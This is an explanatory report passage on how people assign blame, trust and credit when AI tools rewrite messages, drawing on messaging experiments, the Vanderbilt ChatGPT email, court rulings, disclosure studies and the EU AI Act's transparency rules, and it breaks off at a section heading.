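The researchers recruited 113 students at an American university and told them the study was about how people form impressions while messaging. Each student chatted with an anonymous partner who was secretly working for the researchers and followed a script. After five minutes of small talk, the two had ten minutes to agree on how to rank nine people, the top five of whom would get places in a lifeboat. The partner cooperated with some students, using lines such as "Sounds good" and "Makes sense". With others, the partner became difficult, using lines such as "That is wrong" and "I don't get it", and never agreed.

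Some students in each group used WhatsApp. The others used Google Allo, a now-discontinued messaging app that suggested replies. The partner never sent any of the suggested replies.

Afterwards the students divided 100% of the responsibility for the outcome. WhatsApp users split it between themselves and their partner, while Allo users could also give a share to the AI. All of them rated how much they trusted their partner. The researchers excluded 15 conversations with unusual language, which left 24 or 25 in each group.

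| Outcome and app | Student's own share | Partner's share | AI's share | Trust in partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, WhatsApp | 16.5% | 83.5% | Not offered | 1.92 |
| Failed, Allo | 20.1% | 64.0% | 7.5% | 3.04 |
| Succeeded, WhatsApp | 51.8% | 48.2% | Not offered | 4.80 |
| Succeeded, Allo | 48.3% | 47.5% | 1.5% | 5.76 |

The AI's shares of responsibility are trimmed means, which leave out the highest and lowest fifth of the answers. Hohenstein and Jung used them because most students assigned the AI little responsibility and a few assigned it a lot. The AI's ordinary average for failed conversations must be about 16%, since the three shares add up to 100%.

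When the conversation failed, the partner's share of the responsibility was 19.5 percentage points lower with Allo than with WhatsApp. Hohenstein and Jung concluded that the AI had become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame that would otherwise have fallen on a person. When the conversation succeeded, the AI's share was not significantly different from zero. Hohenstein and Jung suggest that people treat the software as an agent in its own right only when something goes wrong.

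### How much of the reversal survives

Much of the difference comes from how students recorded blame. Allo users could assign some of it to the AI, which left less for themselves and the partner, while WhatsApp users could only divide it between the two people. A fairer comparison counts only the blame given to people. Allo users gave the partner 64.0 / (64.0 + 20.1), or about 76%, of that blame, compared with 83.5% for WhatsApp users. The gap is then about 7 points rather than 19.5, and a difference of that size could easily be chance in groups of 24.

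The third box can't be the whole explanation, because students whose conversations succeeded had it too and left it nearly empty. But an even split is the obvious answer after an easy agreement, while a student who has just spent ten minutes with an obstructive stranger has more reason to look for a cause.

The trust ratings avoid this problem, since everyone answered the same questions about the partner. With Allo, students rated a difficult partner 1.12 points higher and a cooperative partner 0.96 points higher, so the gain was similar whether or not there was anything to blame the AI for. That suggests something about Allo made people more trusting in general. Hohenstein and Jung think the cheerful suggestions on the screen may have done this. They also acknowledge that the apps belonged to different companies, although many WhatsApp users didn't know Facebook owned it.

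The students may have blamed the AI because they thought it had supplied the rude words. The partner never used the AI's suggestions, but the students could not see that. The script's lines came from a collection of smart replies that people had rated as clearly positive or negative for an earlier study, so on Allo the partner sounded like somebody tapping ready-made answers. The students could see such answers on their own screens.

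The experiment gives some evidence that people partly blame software for a stranger's rudeness, but it doesn't show how much blame they assign to it. A better test would use a single app with suggestions switched on or off, and let both groups assign blame to "the app". The later study of 219 pairs used one app for everybody, but it measured how cooperative partners seemed rather than who was to blame.

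Khadpe and colleagues explain the reversal by proposing that AI help makes a message weaker evidence of its sender's character, but their results supported this least for harsh messages.

### Blame in other kinds of work with AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four later studies, outside messaging, that seem to contradict Hohenstein and Jung. About 1,800 participants read about a two-member team that handled bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting applicants from a protected group. It was unclear which member had caused the mistake. Participants held a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined being that team member themselves. They seemed to think the AI had less freedom to choose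 and was therefore less responsible.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Hohenstein and Jung compared conversations with and without AI, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague in the same role. People could put some blame on an AI, but less than they would on a person in that role. If a colleague had reworded Owen's reply, Ruth would probably be angrier with that colleague than with a writing tool, and would blame Owen less.

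Blame also depends on how much the software decided. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 people a description of an AI system that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, each from 0 to 100, so the two ratings did not have to add up to 100.

| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
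|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Owen asked for a more polished reply, but the tool turned a guess into a promise. That resembles the second row, where the AI got more of the blame. But the user in that story did not approve the hacking, whereas Owen could see the new sentence before he sent it. Ruth doesn't know what he asked for, so she can't tell which row describes him.

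When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. This lowered the user's share of causal responsibility but not the AI's. Responsibility also spread to the people behind the system in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025), where 298 participants read about a patient who harmed herself after contacting either a human helpline worker or a chatbot. When the worker was cold, participants blamed the worker more than the person who had trained the staff or the clinician who had recommended the service. When the chatbot was cold, they blamed the chatbot, its designer and the clinician about equally. An employer who tells staff to use a writing tool is in a similar position to the clinician.

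People disagree about whether it makes sense to blame software at all. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), some participants rejected the idea, while those who accepted it blamed the AI about as much as its designer and user. This may be why a few of the lifeboat students gave the AI a large share of the blame and most gave it little. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes a study in which people tended to blame an AI more when they saw it as having a human-like mind. The researcher sometimes encouraged this view by giving the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. A writing assistant with a name and a chatty manner might therefore attract more blame than a button marked "Rewrite".

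Hohenstein and Jung found that AI gets no credit for success, but this may not hold for other tools. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a driving study in which participants held an AI-powered assistant partly responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones, even though they described it as just a tool.

### Four ways a rewrite can fail

A rewrite can have the wrong tone, change the meaning, or state something false. It can also cause trouble simply because the recipient learns that AI wrote it. The table lists what each party might be blamed for in each case.

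| Failure | Sender | Recipient | Employer | Tool maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tone | Not rereading the message | Taking offence at a few words | Urging staff to use the tool for delicate messages | A default tone that doesn't suit the occasion |
| Changed meaning | Approving a commitment by accident | Relying on it without confirming | Having no check on important messages | Altering claims when asked to alter style |
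| False statement | Not checking the facts | Passing it on | Having no review before publication | Software that invents facts |
| Exposure as AI-written | Not writing a personal message personally | Assuming the worst, or accusing the wrong person | Allowing AI for messages that need a human writer | Very little, since the tool did what the sender asked |

The lifeboat experiment is the best evidence on tone, because much of what went wrong was the partner's manner. In September 2026, the Australian politician Andrew Hastie told a parliamentary inquiry that Microsoft's Copilot had suggested the reply "congratulations!" to a terminally ill man who was using assisted dying. *Andrew Hastie Says Microsoft Copilot Suggested "congratulations!"* (Hunt, 2026) reports the remark as a complaint about the software. A suggestion is easy to blame on the tool because the user has not yet adopted it. If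 a politician sent that reply, the man's family would be unlikely to accept Copilot as the whole explanation.

There are more rules than experiments about AI changing a message's meaning. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* argues that researchers must check that a text still matches their original message after AI has proofread it. This makes the sender responsible for checking even for changes nobody asked for. The rule is reasonable because only the sender knows what the message was supposed to mean. For example, Ruth can't tell that "probably" has disappeared from Owen's email.

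*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and published it. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Robin had written it by hand from material on the internet, generated it with an ordinary chatbot, or used a chatbot trained on Robin's own writing.

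Using AI did not significantly reduce Robin's blame for disinformation in any country with a usable comparison. Blame ratings in the United States and China were about the same whether or not Robin used AI, while British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more, out of 100, for using it. One American participant explained, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Singapore had no usable comparison because a programming error forced the researchers to discard the groups that read about a hand-written post. Robin received 12 to 25 points less credit for the useful post when using an ordinary chatbot.

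Robin's fault was publishing without checking, and using the chatbot didn't excuse that. The lifeboat students might have answered differently because a partner's rudeness in a live chat isn't obviously a failure to check anything. Earp and colleagues also tested text that AI wrote in full for the public, so their result may overstate the blame for a sender whose accurate draft became false in a rewrite.

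A message with no mistakes can still go wrong if the recipient notices that AI was involved. *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI-written apologies, describes two experiments by researchers at Shenzhen University and Cardiff Business School, with 546 and 561 participants. The participants, mostly Chinese students, imagined being an instructor receiving an apology or a teacher receiving a thank-you letter. Signs of AI involvement made the messages seem less sincere, and clear signs had a stronger effect than ambiguous ones.

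Other senders may be affected too. Participants who first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious of a later message with no signs of AI, and judged it less sincere. When the message was a thank-you letter, their suspicion also made them want to return the kindness less. If Ruth discovers that one colleague sends generated thanks, the next colleague to thank her may get less credit for it.

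### How senders see their own part

Senders and recipients may disagree about who is responsible. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) asked people who had written essays and stories how willing they were to take responsibility for four possible criticisms of their text. Writers who had AI help were generally less willing than those who had worked alone, particularly when the AI had generated the content. Owen may therefore feel that the promise came partly from the tool, while Ruth holds him to all of it.

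This seems to conflict with the studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, in which people took more responsibility for a mistake when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human. But without AI, these writers would have had nobody to share the criticism with.

Senders can also blame themselves for using AI, even when the message goes well. Associated Press' *'I had AI write my breakup text'* (2026) is about people who feel guilty for using ChatGPT to write personal messages. They may think they should have written the messages themselves. Many students thought the same about the best-known message that failed because people found out AI had been used.

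### The Vanderbilt email

On 13 February 2023, a gunman killed three students and injured five others at Michigan State University. Three days later, an equity, diversity and inclusion office at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee emailed students and staff at Peabody, the university's education college, urging them to take care of one another and build a safe, inclusive campus. *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) describes a line in small print at the bottom of the email identifying the text as a paraphrase from ChatGPT.

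*Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023), in the student newspaper The Vanderbilt Hustler, reports angry reactions to the email. A recent graduate saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community. A student from Michigan, whose sister attended MSU, called the use of ChatGPT disgusting. Another student thought it was wrong "whether ChatGPT provided a single word or the entire spiel".

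The email also wrongly referred to several recent shootings in Michigan, when there had been only one. It mentioned Peabody once and nothing else specific to Vanderbilt. The newspaper pointed out the mistake, but none of the students it quoted complained about it. They objected that the senders had not taken the trouble to find their own words. None of them blamed ChatGPT or its maker, OpenAI. Some also blamed the university's leaders, and one said that official statements about tragedies were always empty and that this one only made it obvious.

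The office's associate dean, one of three people who had signed the email, apologised the next day and called the use of ChatGPT poor judgment. The associate dean said that the office still believed in the email's message, but that generating it with ChatGPT at a time of sorrow contradicted the college's values. The apology was therefore for using the tool, not for what the email said.

The employer treated the signers differently from everybody above them. Camilla Benbow, the dean of Peabody, announced that the associate dean and an assistant dean would temporarily step back from their positions while the college reviewed the incident. According to The Vanderbilt Hustler (2023), Benbow wrote that the email had not gone through the usual process, that administrators had not known about it, and that it had missed the need for personal connection and empathy. Her statement, quoted by NBC Palm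 Springs (2023), described that process as having "multiple layers of review". Missing a review would be a fault in any official email, even one written by a person, while the complaint about empathy was specific to this email.

Both deans returned to their roles on 11 April, a little over seven weeks later. Benbow said only that the college had addressed the issues that led them to step back. The Vanderbilt Hustler quoted a student who called the email a careless mistake and thought the deans had been punished enough.

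The Vanderbilt case is unusual. ChatGPT was less than three months old, and using it was novel enough to make national news. Many of the angriest comments under the newspaper's article attacked the office's existence, and those commenters would probably have disliked any email from it. It is also unclear how much of the text ChatGPT wrote, since "paraphrase" could describe a rewrite of a human draft or a light edit of generated text, and most people judged the email without knowing which it was. In Elish's cases the public overlooked the machine's part in a failure and blamed the humans, whereas at Vanderbilt people blamed the humans because they knew about the machine's part.

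### Formal responsibility

Courts and professional bodies have mostly held that whoever submits a text is responsible for it. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* quotes the rule of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which makes authors responsible for the whole of their papers, including any text a tool supplied, and says AI systems can't be authors because nobody can hold them accountable.

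Judges have applied the same principle to lawyers. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal. The newspaper describes the fine as one of a growing number of penalties for lawyers who submit AI-generated documents without checking them. Lawyers had to check their filings long before chatbots existed, so using AI was not itself an offence.

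A 2026 ruling in New South Wales was tougher, because the company had not tried to mislead anyone. Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* describes a firm that asked ChatGPT how to apply to the state's Industrial Relations Commission to challenge the seizure of $80,000 worth of imported fireworks. The chatbot gave it an email address that did not exist, and the firm sent its application there the day before the deadline. Commissioner Julian Arndt refused to treat the application as valid or to allow more time, and said the case showed the risk of relying on a chatbot without checking its answers. The firm must pay to destroy the fireworks, which could cost more than $100,000.

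Nobody disputed that ChatGPT got the address wrong, but the user bore the whole loss. This case is closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than anything that happened at Vanderbilt, except that the firm could have looked up the address in a minute.

Users can't easily shift responsibility to the tool's maker. *Generative AI and future education*, a review of research, notes that the terms of use of AI tools often protect the companies from responsibility for inaccurate output. Carro and Lagnado's participants, however, saw the developer as a major cause of harm. Ruth might well think the software company owes her manager an apology, but Owen probably accepted terms that protect the company.

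There is a philosophical argument for holding the sender answerable. *Authorship and ChatGPT* holds that a text produced by ChatGPT alone has no author, because nobody intended to communicate anything by it. Readers therefore have nobody to ask to explain or justify it. When Owen reads such a text and sends it to Ruth as his own, she can ask him. He becomes what Goffman called the principal, the person whose position the words express, even if he didn't choose the words.

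An Arizona case shows what happens when nobody can take that role. At a sentencing for manslaughter, the victim's family played an AI-generated video in which the dead man appeared to forgive his killer, in words his sister had imagined. The judge treated the forgiveness as coming from the victim's heart and imposed 10.5 years. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, reports that the state's Court of Appeals overturned the sentence on 30 September 2026. The family had disclosed the use of AI, but the court held that this did not fix the problem of presenting the sister's words as the victim's own. The sister could have made the same statement under her own name. Ordinary rewrites seldom raise this problem because a living sender has approved them, but it would arise if software sent messages in Owen's name that he had never seen.

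### When AI softens blame and when using it is the offence

The lifeboat students and the Vanderbilt students reacted so differently largely because they had different complaints. The lifeboat students objected to what their partner wrote. If software might have chosen the words, they reveal less about the partner, and the students can direct some of their anger elsewhere. The Vanderbilt students objected that the senders had not written the email themselves. The use of ChatGPT was the failure they objected to, so it gave them no reason to blame the senders less. Robin's case is similar, since a reader who blames someone for not checking a text is unlikely to blame them less because a chatbot produced it.

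Blame probably also depends on whether the sender chose the tool. Allo showed suggestions to everyone who used it, so a student could see a partner's smart replies as part of the app. The Vanderbilt office had to open ChatGPT and ask for help. If Owen's company turned on automatic rewriting for all staff, Ruth might blame the company more for a stiff or misleading email. No experiment has varied whether the sender chose the tool while keeping the message the same.

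Recipients in these studies also learned about the AI from an app, a notice or the researchers, rather than from the sender. A sender who mentions it only after a complaint has an obvious motive, and the recipient usually can't check the story. Owen is more likely to be believed if he shows Ruth his original draft with "probably" in it. She may then accept that he never meant to promise anything, but ask why he didn't read two lines before sending them. The explanation would still help him when the message was about a late set of figures, because carelessness is less serious than breaking a promise. If he gave the same explanation for a condolence message, a grieving colleague would learn that he had not read what he sent.

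## The choice to disclose AI help or stay silent

Ruth could add to her note, "I asked ChatGPT to make this friendlier." If she did, Owen would probably think a little less of her. If she says nothing, he will probably assume she wrote the note herself and give her credit for its warmth. But a colleague might tell him that she uses ChatGPT on her messages, and he might then mind her silence more than her use of the chatbot.

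Some participants in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) were reluctant to disclose that they used AI. One said, "I don't tend to tell people I use AI for my emails", and another would probably be ashamed to admit using it. Willingness to disclose often depended on the audience. Some people would tell colleagues but not clients, and one lecturer would not tell AI-loving colleagues about an AI experiment that had failed. People who were willing to disclose their AI use did not necessarily feel proud of the work or see it as their own.

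### What disclosure costs

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments on disclosure with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers, legal analysts and investors. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust fell in every experiment when someone disclosed AI use. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust also fell when job applicants admitted that AI had helped with a cover letter, the case closest to a personal message.

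Participants who knew AI well and used it often reacted in the same way. Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, and trust still fell. Ruth's line about making the note friendlier would probably not fully protect her either. Trust might fall only a little, though, as it did when Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins told readers that AI had refined JT's work email.

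Schilke told Ober that trust drops further when somebody else reveals the AI use, for example after running a detector, than when the user discloses it. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), an article for The Conversation that the University of Arizona republished, Schilke and Reimann conclude that disclosure may therefore be the better policy, even though it also lowers trust.

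*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) attributes the loss of trust after disclosure to AI use seeming illegitimate, meaning out of line with how people expect others to do things. It divides this into three concerns: the behaviour seems unusual, the person seems less committed to the work, and the result seems less authentically theirs. These concerns came up in written interviews, and in a later experiment people who disclosed AI use were rated worse on all three and trusted less. One example is a human resources manager who discloses that ChatGPT helped to shortlist job candidates. Some of the team may trust the manager's decisions less because hiring normally calls for a person's own judgement.

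Concern about the writer's commitment and authenticity resembles the reaction to John's apology, where the label disclosing AI help made his kind words weaker evidence that he was kind. If people also object because using AI seems unusual, some of the penalty may depend on how many others seem to use it.

Disclosure doesn't always lower trust. It made no detectable difference to strangers in the trust game, and *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) cites an advertising study in which disclosure raised trust in some cases and lowered it in others. The experiments the paper reviews used American, Dutch and British participants, so senders elsewhere have less evidence to guide them.

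### When honesty is the better bet

Ruth can treat silence as a gamble. Let *u* be Owen's opinion of her if he never learns about the chatbot, *d* his opinion if she tells him, and *e* his opinion if he finds out some other way. If the chance of exposure is *q*, his opinion after she stays silent will on average be

(1 − *q*) × *u* + *q* × *e*

Honesty is the better bet when *d* is higher than this. Rearranging gives

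*q* > (*u* − *d*) / (*u* − *e*)

Disclosing AI help is better for the sender when the chance of being found out is greater than the harm from disclosing divided by the harm from being found out. If being found out does twice as much harm as disclosing, then disclosing is better when the chance of being found out is above one half.

Two of the three numbers come from Zhu and Molnar's ratings of Alex's emails. Readers who were told nothing gave Alex an average of 0.43, and readers who knew that a chatbot had written everything gave −0.94, so disclosure lowered the average by 1.37. Zhu and Molnar did not test exposure, so the first column of the table is an assumption, chosen to show how the answer changes.

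| Assumed opinion after exposure | Cost of exposure | Honesty is the better bet if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| −0.94, the same as after disclosure | 1.37 | 100%, so never |
| −1.44, half a point worse than after disclosure | 1.87 | 73% |
| −2.31, twice the cost of disclosure | 2.74 | 50% |
| −5.05, four times the cost of disclosure | 5.48 | 25% |

The last row is probably impossible. The scores are standardised, so −5.05 is about five standard deviations below a typical impression, and a scale from 1 to 7 leaves almost no room for that. A sender who cares only about the reader's opinion of a single message written entirely by a chatbot should therefore stay silent unless exposure is fairly likely. Exposure is usually unlikely, because readers rarely suspect AI and often guess wrong when they do.

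The −0.94 may not apply when Alex admits using the chatbot, because the survey, not Alex, told readers about it. Readers might give Alex some credit for being honest. If so, the penalty for disclosure would be smaller than 1.37, and disclosure would be a better choice.

Ruth's case also differs because her chatbot only rewrote a draft. Suppose Owen believes her if she explains this, but assumes the chatbot wrote the whole email if he finds out for himself. The ratings of JT's work email then allow a rough estimate. Readers' trust was 5.53 when JT wrote alone, 5.38 when AI refined the text and 4.11 when AI wrote it. Disclosure would lower Owen's trust by 0.15 points and exposure would lower it by 1.42, so Ruth would keep more trust on average by disclosing if the chance of exposure were above about 11%. If Owen only half believed her and his trust fell by 0.5 points, the threshold would rise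 to 35%.

Ruth will also write to Owen again. If each rewritten email carries a separate 1% chance of exposure, the chance that he finds out is about 11% after 12 emails and 50% after 69. Once he finds out, he might doubt all the earlier emails too. Mentioning once, perhaps over lunch, that she uses a chatbot for tone could cover the whole series. But silence would let her enjoy his better opinion of her in the meantime, which the calculation ignores.

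### Whether people object to secrecy

People say they prefer AI use to be open, at least when a question brings up disclosure. Surveys led by Zoe Purcell in 2021 and 2022 tested this. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2023), 477 British adults saw examples of tools that changed text, voices or video. They rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it would be to use each tool openly and how acceptable to use it secretly. Open use averaged 3.41 and secret use 2.72.

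Each of the 765 Americans in the second survey saw either tools that announced their own use or tools that didn't. Open use averaged 56.9 out of 100 and secret use 53.6, a gap that was not statistically significant. The survey's design is a likelier reason for this result than Americans caring less about secrecy than the British, though that is possible. Asking about open and secret use side by side invites people to apply a principle, whereas someone who sees only a tool with no notice may never think about the missing notice. Owen could believe that people should disclose AI help and still not notice that Ruth hasn't.

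Participants who thought that a tool hid information about its user found it less acceptable, and this belief affected their judgment more when the use was secret. Polishing a message can hide information such as the sender's mood, and a reader who thinks it has done so has a reason to want to know about the rewrite.

British participants, like the American ones, thought others were likelier than themselves to use the tools, rating others' likelihood at 3.73 out of 5 and their own at 2.80. Purcell and colleagues also conclude that people expect others to use the tools less responsibly than they would themselves. Their evidence is that people's standards matched their expectations of their own use more closely than their expectations of other people's. When American participants rated their own use of a tool 10 points more acceptable, they rated themselves about 8 points likelier to use it.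 For other people's use, the same difference in acceptability went with an increase of only about 3 points.

"Irresponsible" is a strong word for this result, because people's standards naturally predict their own behaviour better than that of strangers, who have their own standards. The surveys also covered altered faces and voices, and the American one tested only strong alterations, so the answers don't describe a mild rewrite of an email.

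### Kinder judgements of one's own use

Senders and recipients may also disagree about what there is to disclose. The Rotterdam School of Management (2024) describes nine studies by Begum Celiktutan, Anne-Kathrin Klesse and Mirjam Tuk, with almost 5,500 participants. Half of the participants used ChatGPT to produce something, such as a job application or a student assignment, or imagined doing so. The other half thought about somebody else doing the same. Participants credited themselves with about 54% of their own work, but other people with only about 38% of theirs.

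They found their own use of ChatGPT more acceptable because, as they saw it, they took inspiration from it while other people handed the task over to it. The American participants in Purcell's survey rated others' use as slightly more acceptable than their own (57.6 versus 52.9). The two results may concern different uses of AI, since people who would be embarrassed to alter their own face on a video call may be quite comfortable asking ChatGPT for help with an assignment.

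Ruth probably thinks of her note as her own message in a better tone. Owen, hearing "I used ChatGPT", may picture her typing one line and pasting in the answer. Neither view is clearly wrong, because most of the words are the chatbot's, but the request, the deadline and the decision to write are Ruth's.

If Ruth disclosed what the tool did, Owen would have to guess less. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* cites focus groups whose members wanted more than a bare label when AI had contributed substantially. But Ruth may still leave out what Owen would care about most. She could truthfully write "I asked it to make this friendlier" without telling him that the chatbot invented her knowledge of his workload.

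### Whether silence deceives

A low chance of being found out doesn't make it right to stay silent about AI help. Sahebi and Montefiore (2026) argue in *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*, an article that Macquarie University republished from The Conversation, that undisclosed use is deceptive, and that whether the deception matters morally depends on the case. They draw on the philosopher John Danaher, who distinguishes deception about the outside world from deception about one's own thoughts, feelings and abilities.

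In a mild example from Sahebi and Montefiore, a person tidies up meeting notes with AI and accepts a colleague's praise for the notes' clarity. The colleague may be right that the person can write clear notes, but wrong that these notes show it. Sahebi and Montefiore find this objectionable but permissible, because it is trivial and nobody has to report everything they do.

In a more serious example, a woman's oldest friend gives a moving eulogy at her funeral, and the woman's child later learns that AI wrote it. The friend may have felt the affection that the speech expressed, but the mourners mistakenly took the speech as a demonstration of it. Sahebi and Montefiore argue that when people present AI text about themselves as their own, they signal that they wrote it and that they agree with it. Hiding the AI deprives others of information they need to form true beliefs, which is wrong if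 they deserve to have it. But a friend too overcome by grief to write might permissibly let AI write the eulogy and endorse the result.

The argument's weak point is that it defines deception, roughly, as trying to make someone believe what you know to be false. Ruth lets Owen assume she wrote the note without help, but she isn't trying to make him believe it. The argument is stronger as a claim about what readers are entitled to know, but then someone has to decide what Owen is entitled to know about how a reminder was written.

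People who defend staying silent can point to help that senders have never had to mention, most easily spellcheck. Sahebi and Montefiore accept that comparison for most purposes, since it rarely matters whether someone spells well. It would matter a great deal at a spelling competition. Similarly, undisclosed help with warmth matters most when the reader is using the message to judge how warm the sender is. Ruth's reminder is mostly about sales figures, so her silence seems closer to the meeting notes example than to the eulogy. Staying silent about a rewritten apology would be more like the eulogy.

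Secretaries and speechwriters are a better comparison because they supply whole sentences. A chief executive may sign a letter that someone else wrote entirely, and few people would call it a fraud. Readers know about this custom, so it works as a standing disclosure and protects the sender. No such custom protects Ruth yet. Zhu and Molnar's uninformed readers judged Alex as if Alex had written every word. Zhu and Molnar also point out that a job applicant may ask an experienced colleague to write the cover letter, and that an apology may come from a template. Such help took some effort to find, but AI makes it available for every message.

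Academic authorship offers a stronger defence of using AI. In *Authorship without writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) compare drafting a paper with AI, under certain conditions, to senior authorship, in which a researcher can count as an author of a paper that others drafted. They conclude that research fields should either accept AI drafts as legitimate or revise their rules on authorship. This argument defends using AI better than it defends hiding it, and their own paper declares that ChatGPT helped to format one box. The argument also fits personal messages less well, because the recipient of a condolence letter wants to know that somebody cared, whereas readers of a research paper mainly need its claims to be right.

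The most serious objection to a general duty to disclose AI help is that it would burden people who need the help. A colleague writing in a third language, or one with dyslexia, might use a rewriting tool for every email. A duty to say so would repeatedly penalize them for prose that fluent writers can produce unaided, and could force them to reveal a disability to people who have no need to know about it. The penalty may be smaller for this kind of help. Zhu and Molnar report that Glikson and Asscher found AI did less harm to an apology when the sender used it only for translation or grammar.

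This objection is strongest when the tool helps a person express what they mean, and weaker when it adds sympathy the sender never had. It also doesn't justify a false statement. If Ruth knew nothing about Owen's week, "I know how busy things have been" would mislead him even if she had typed it herself, and a note disclosing ChatGPT's help wouldn't make it true.

### What the law requires

European Union law puts almost no duty on the sender to disclose AI help. The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets them, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026 but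 left formal adoption until translations were ready, according to the accompanying *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

The table shows what Article 50 requires in situations like Ruth's, on the Commission's reading.

| Situation | Requirement | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool corrects spelling or grammar, polishes style slightly or translates | None | Nobody |
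| A tool rewrites a message so that its style, structure and meaning change | A machine-readable mark in the output | The tool's maker |
| A person reviews an AI-written email and sends it privately | No notice to the recipient | Nobody |
| An AI agent writes to the recipient by itself | A statement that it is AI and whom it acts for | The agent's maker |
| Someone publishes AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, with no human review | A visible label | The person or organisation using the AI |

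The exception for spelling and light polishing covers tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. Ruth's rewrite almost certainly falls outside it, because it turned three blunt sentences into five friendly ones and added a claim. A rewrite that changed only the tone would be harder to classify. Under one passage of the guidelines, editing is substantial if it affects "meaning, style or intent", but the example of a rewrite that needs a mark involves changes to style, structure and meaning together. The Commission expects rewrites to be assessed case by case.

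The mark also wouldn't alert Owen, because software can read it but he would see nothing unusual. The maker must offer a way for people who encounter the text to check for the mark, so he could test the note. He would have to suspect it first, and the mark would have to remain after Ruth copied the note into an email. Information attached to a file would probably be lost. A watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the words themselves, might remain, but 41 words leave little room for one. He would learn from a positive result that AI had generated or altered the text, but he would learn nothing about Ruth's draft.

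If the marks work, undisclosed AI help is more likely to be found out, which strengthens the case for disclosing it. The marks are very new. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower fines for EU institutions and for small and medium-sized businesses.

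Article 50 doesn't require Ruth to tell Owen about the chatbot. Its duties on users don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as rewriting a text to a friend. That exemption doesn't cover Ruth's professional note, but the labelling rule for text applies only to published text. The European Commission says the rule doesn't cover private correspondence, including professional correspondence, or communications within an organisation. Even a message to a whole college, like the Vanderbilt email, would probably count as internal.

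The rule on AI agents comes closest to covering private messages. If an assistant managed Ruth's correspondence and sent reminders without her reading them, its maker would have to design it to tell Owen that it was an AI acting for her. That duty doesn't apply to messages she properly reviews and sends herself, but the Commission adds that the mere possibility of human review is not enough to avoid it. Other laws still apply, so someone who stays silent about AI use as part of a fraud can still be liable for the fraud.

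### Rules at work

Employers can require more disclosure than the law does. In their article for The Conversation, Schilke and Reimann describe voluntary disclosure, compulsory disclosure and a workplace culture that treats AI use as normal. They suggest that a compulsory rule could work if people feared exposure, for instance by AI detectors. This looks risky for rewritten messages because detectors often flag text that AI has barely changed, so an employer relying on one could accuse somebody who had used AI only to correct punctuation.

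A disclosure rule that employers didn't enforce would have the opposite problem. Schilke and Reimann point out that a penalty for disclosure falls on the people who comply, even if their work is as good as everyone else's, and encourages others to hide their AI use. Ruth would lose some of Owen's trust by following the rule, while a colleague who ignored it would probably lose none.

An employer could instead adopt Sahebi and Montefiore's test and require disclosure only when the AI help isn't trivial. That would spare people from labelling every corrected comma, but each sender would have to decide what counts as trivial. Judging by Celiktutan and colleagues' participants, Ruth would tend to see her own rewrite as a little help with tone, and a colleague's as a message the chatbot wrote.

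## How norms may change when rewriting is built into messaging

Ruth had to open a chatbot, give it her draft and copy the friendly note it wrote into an email. Gmail and Outlook now offer the same help in the window where people type. Readers may judge AI help differently once it comes with an ordinary email account, and they may start to judge people who don't use it.

### What Gmail and Outlook offer

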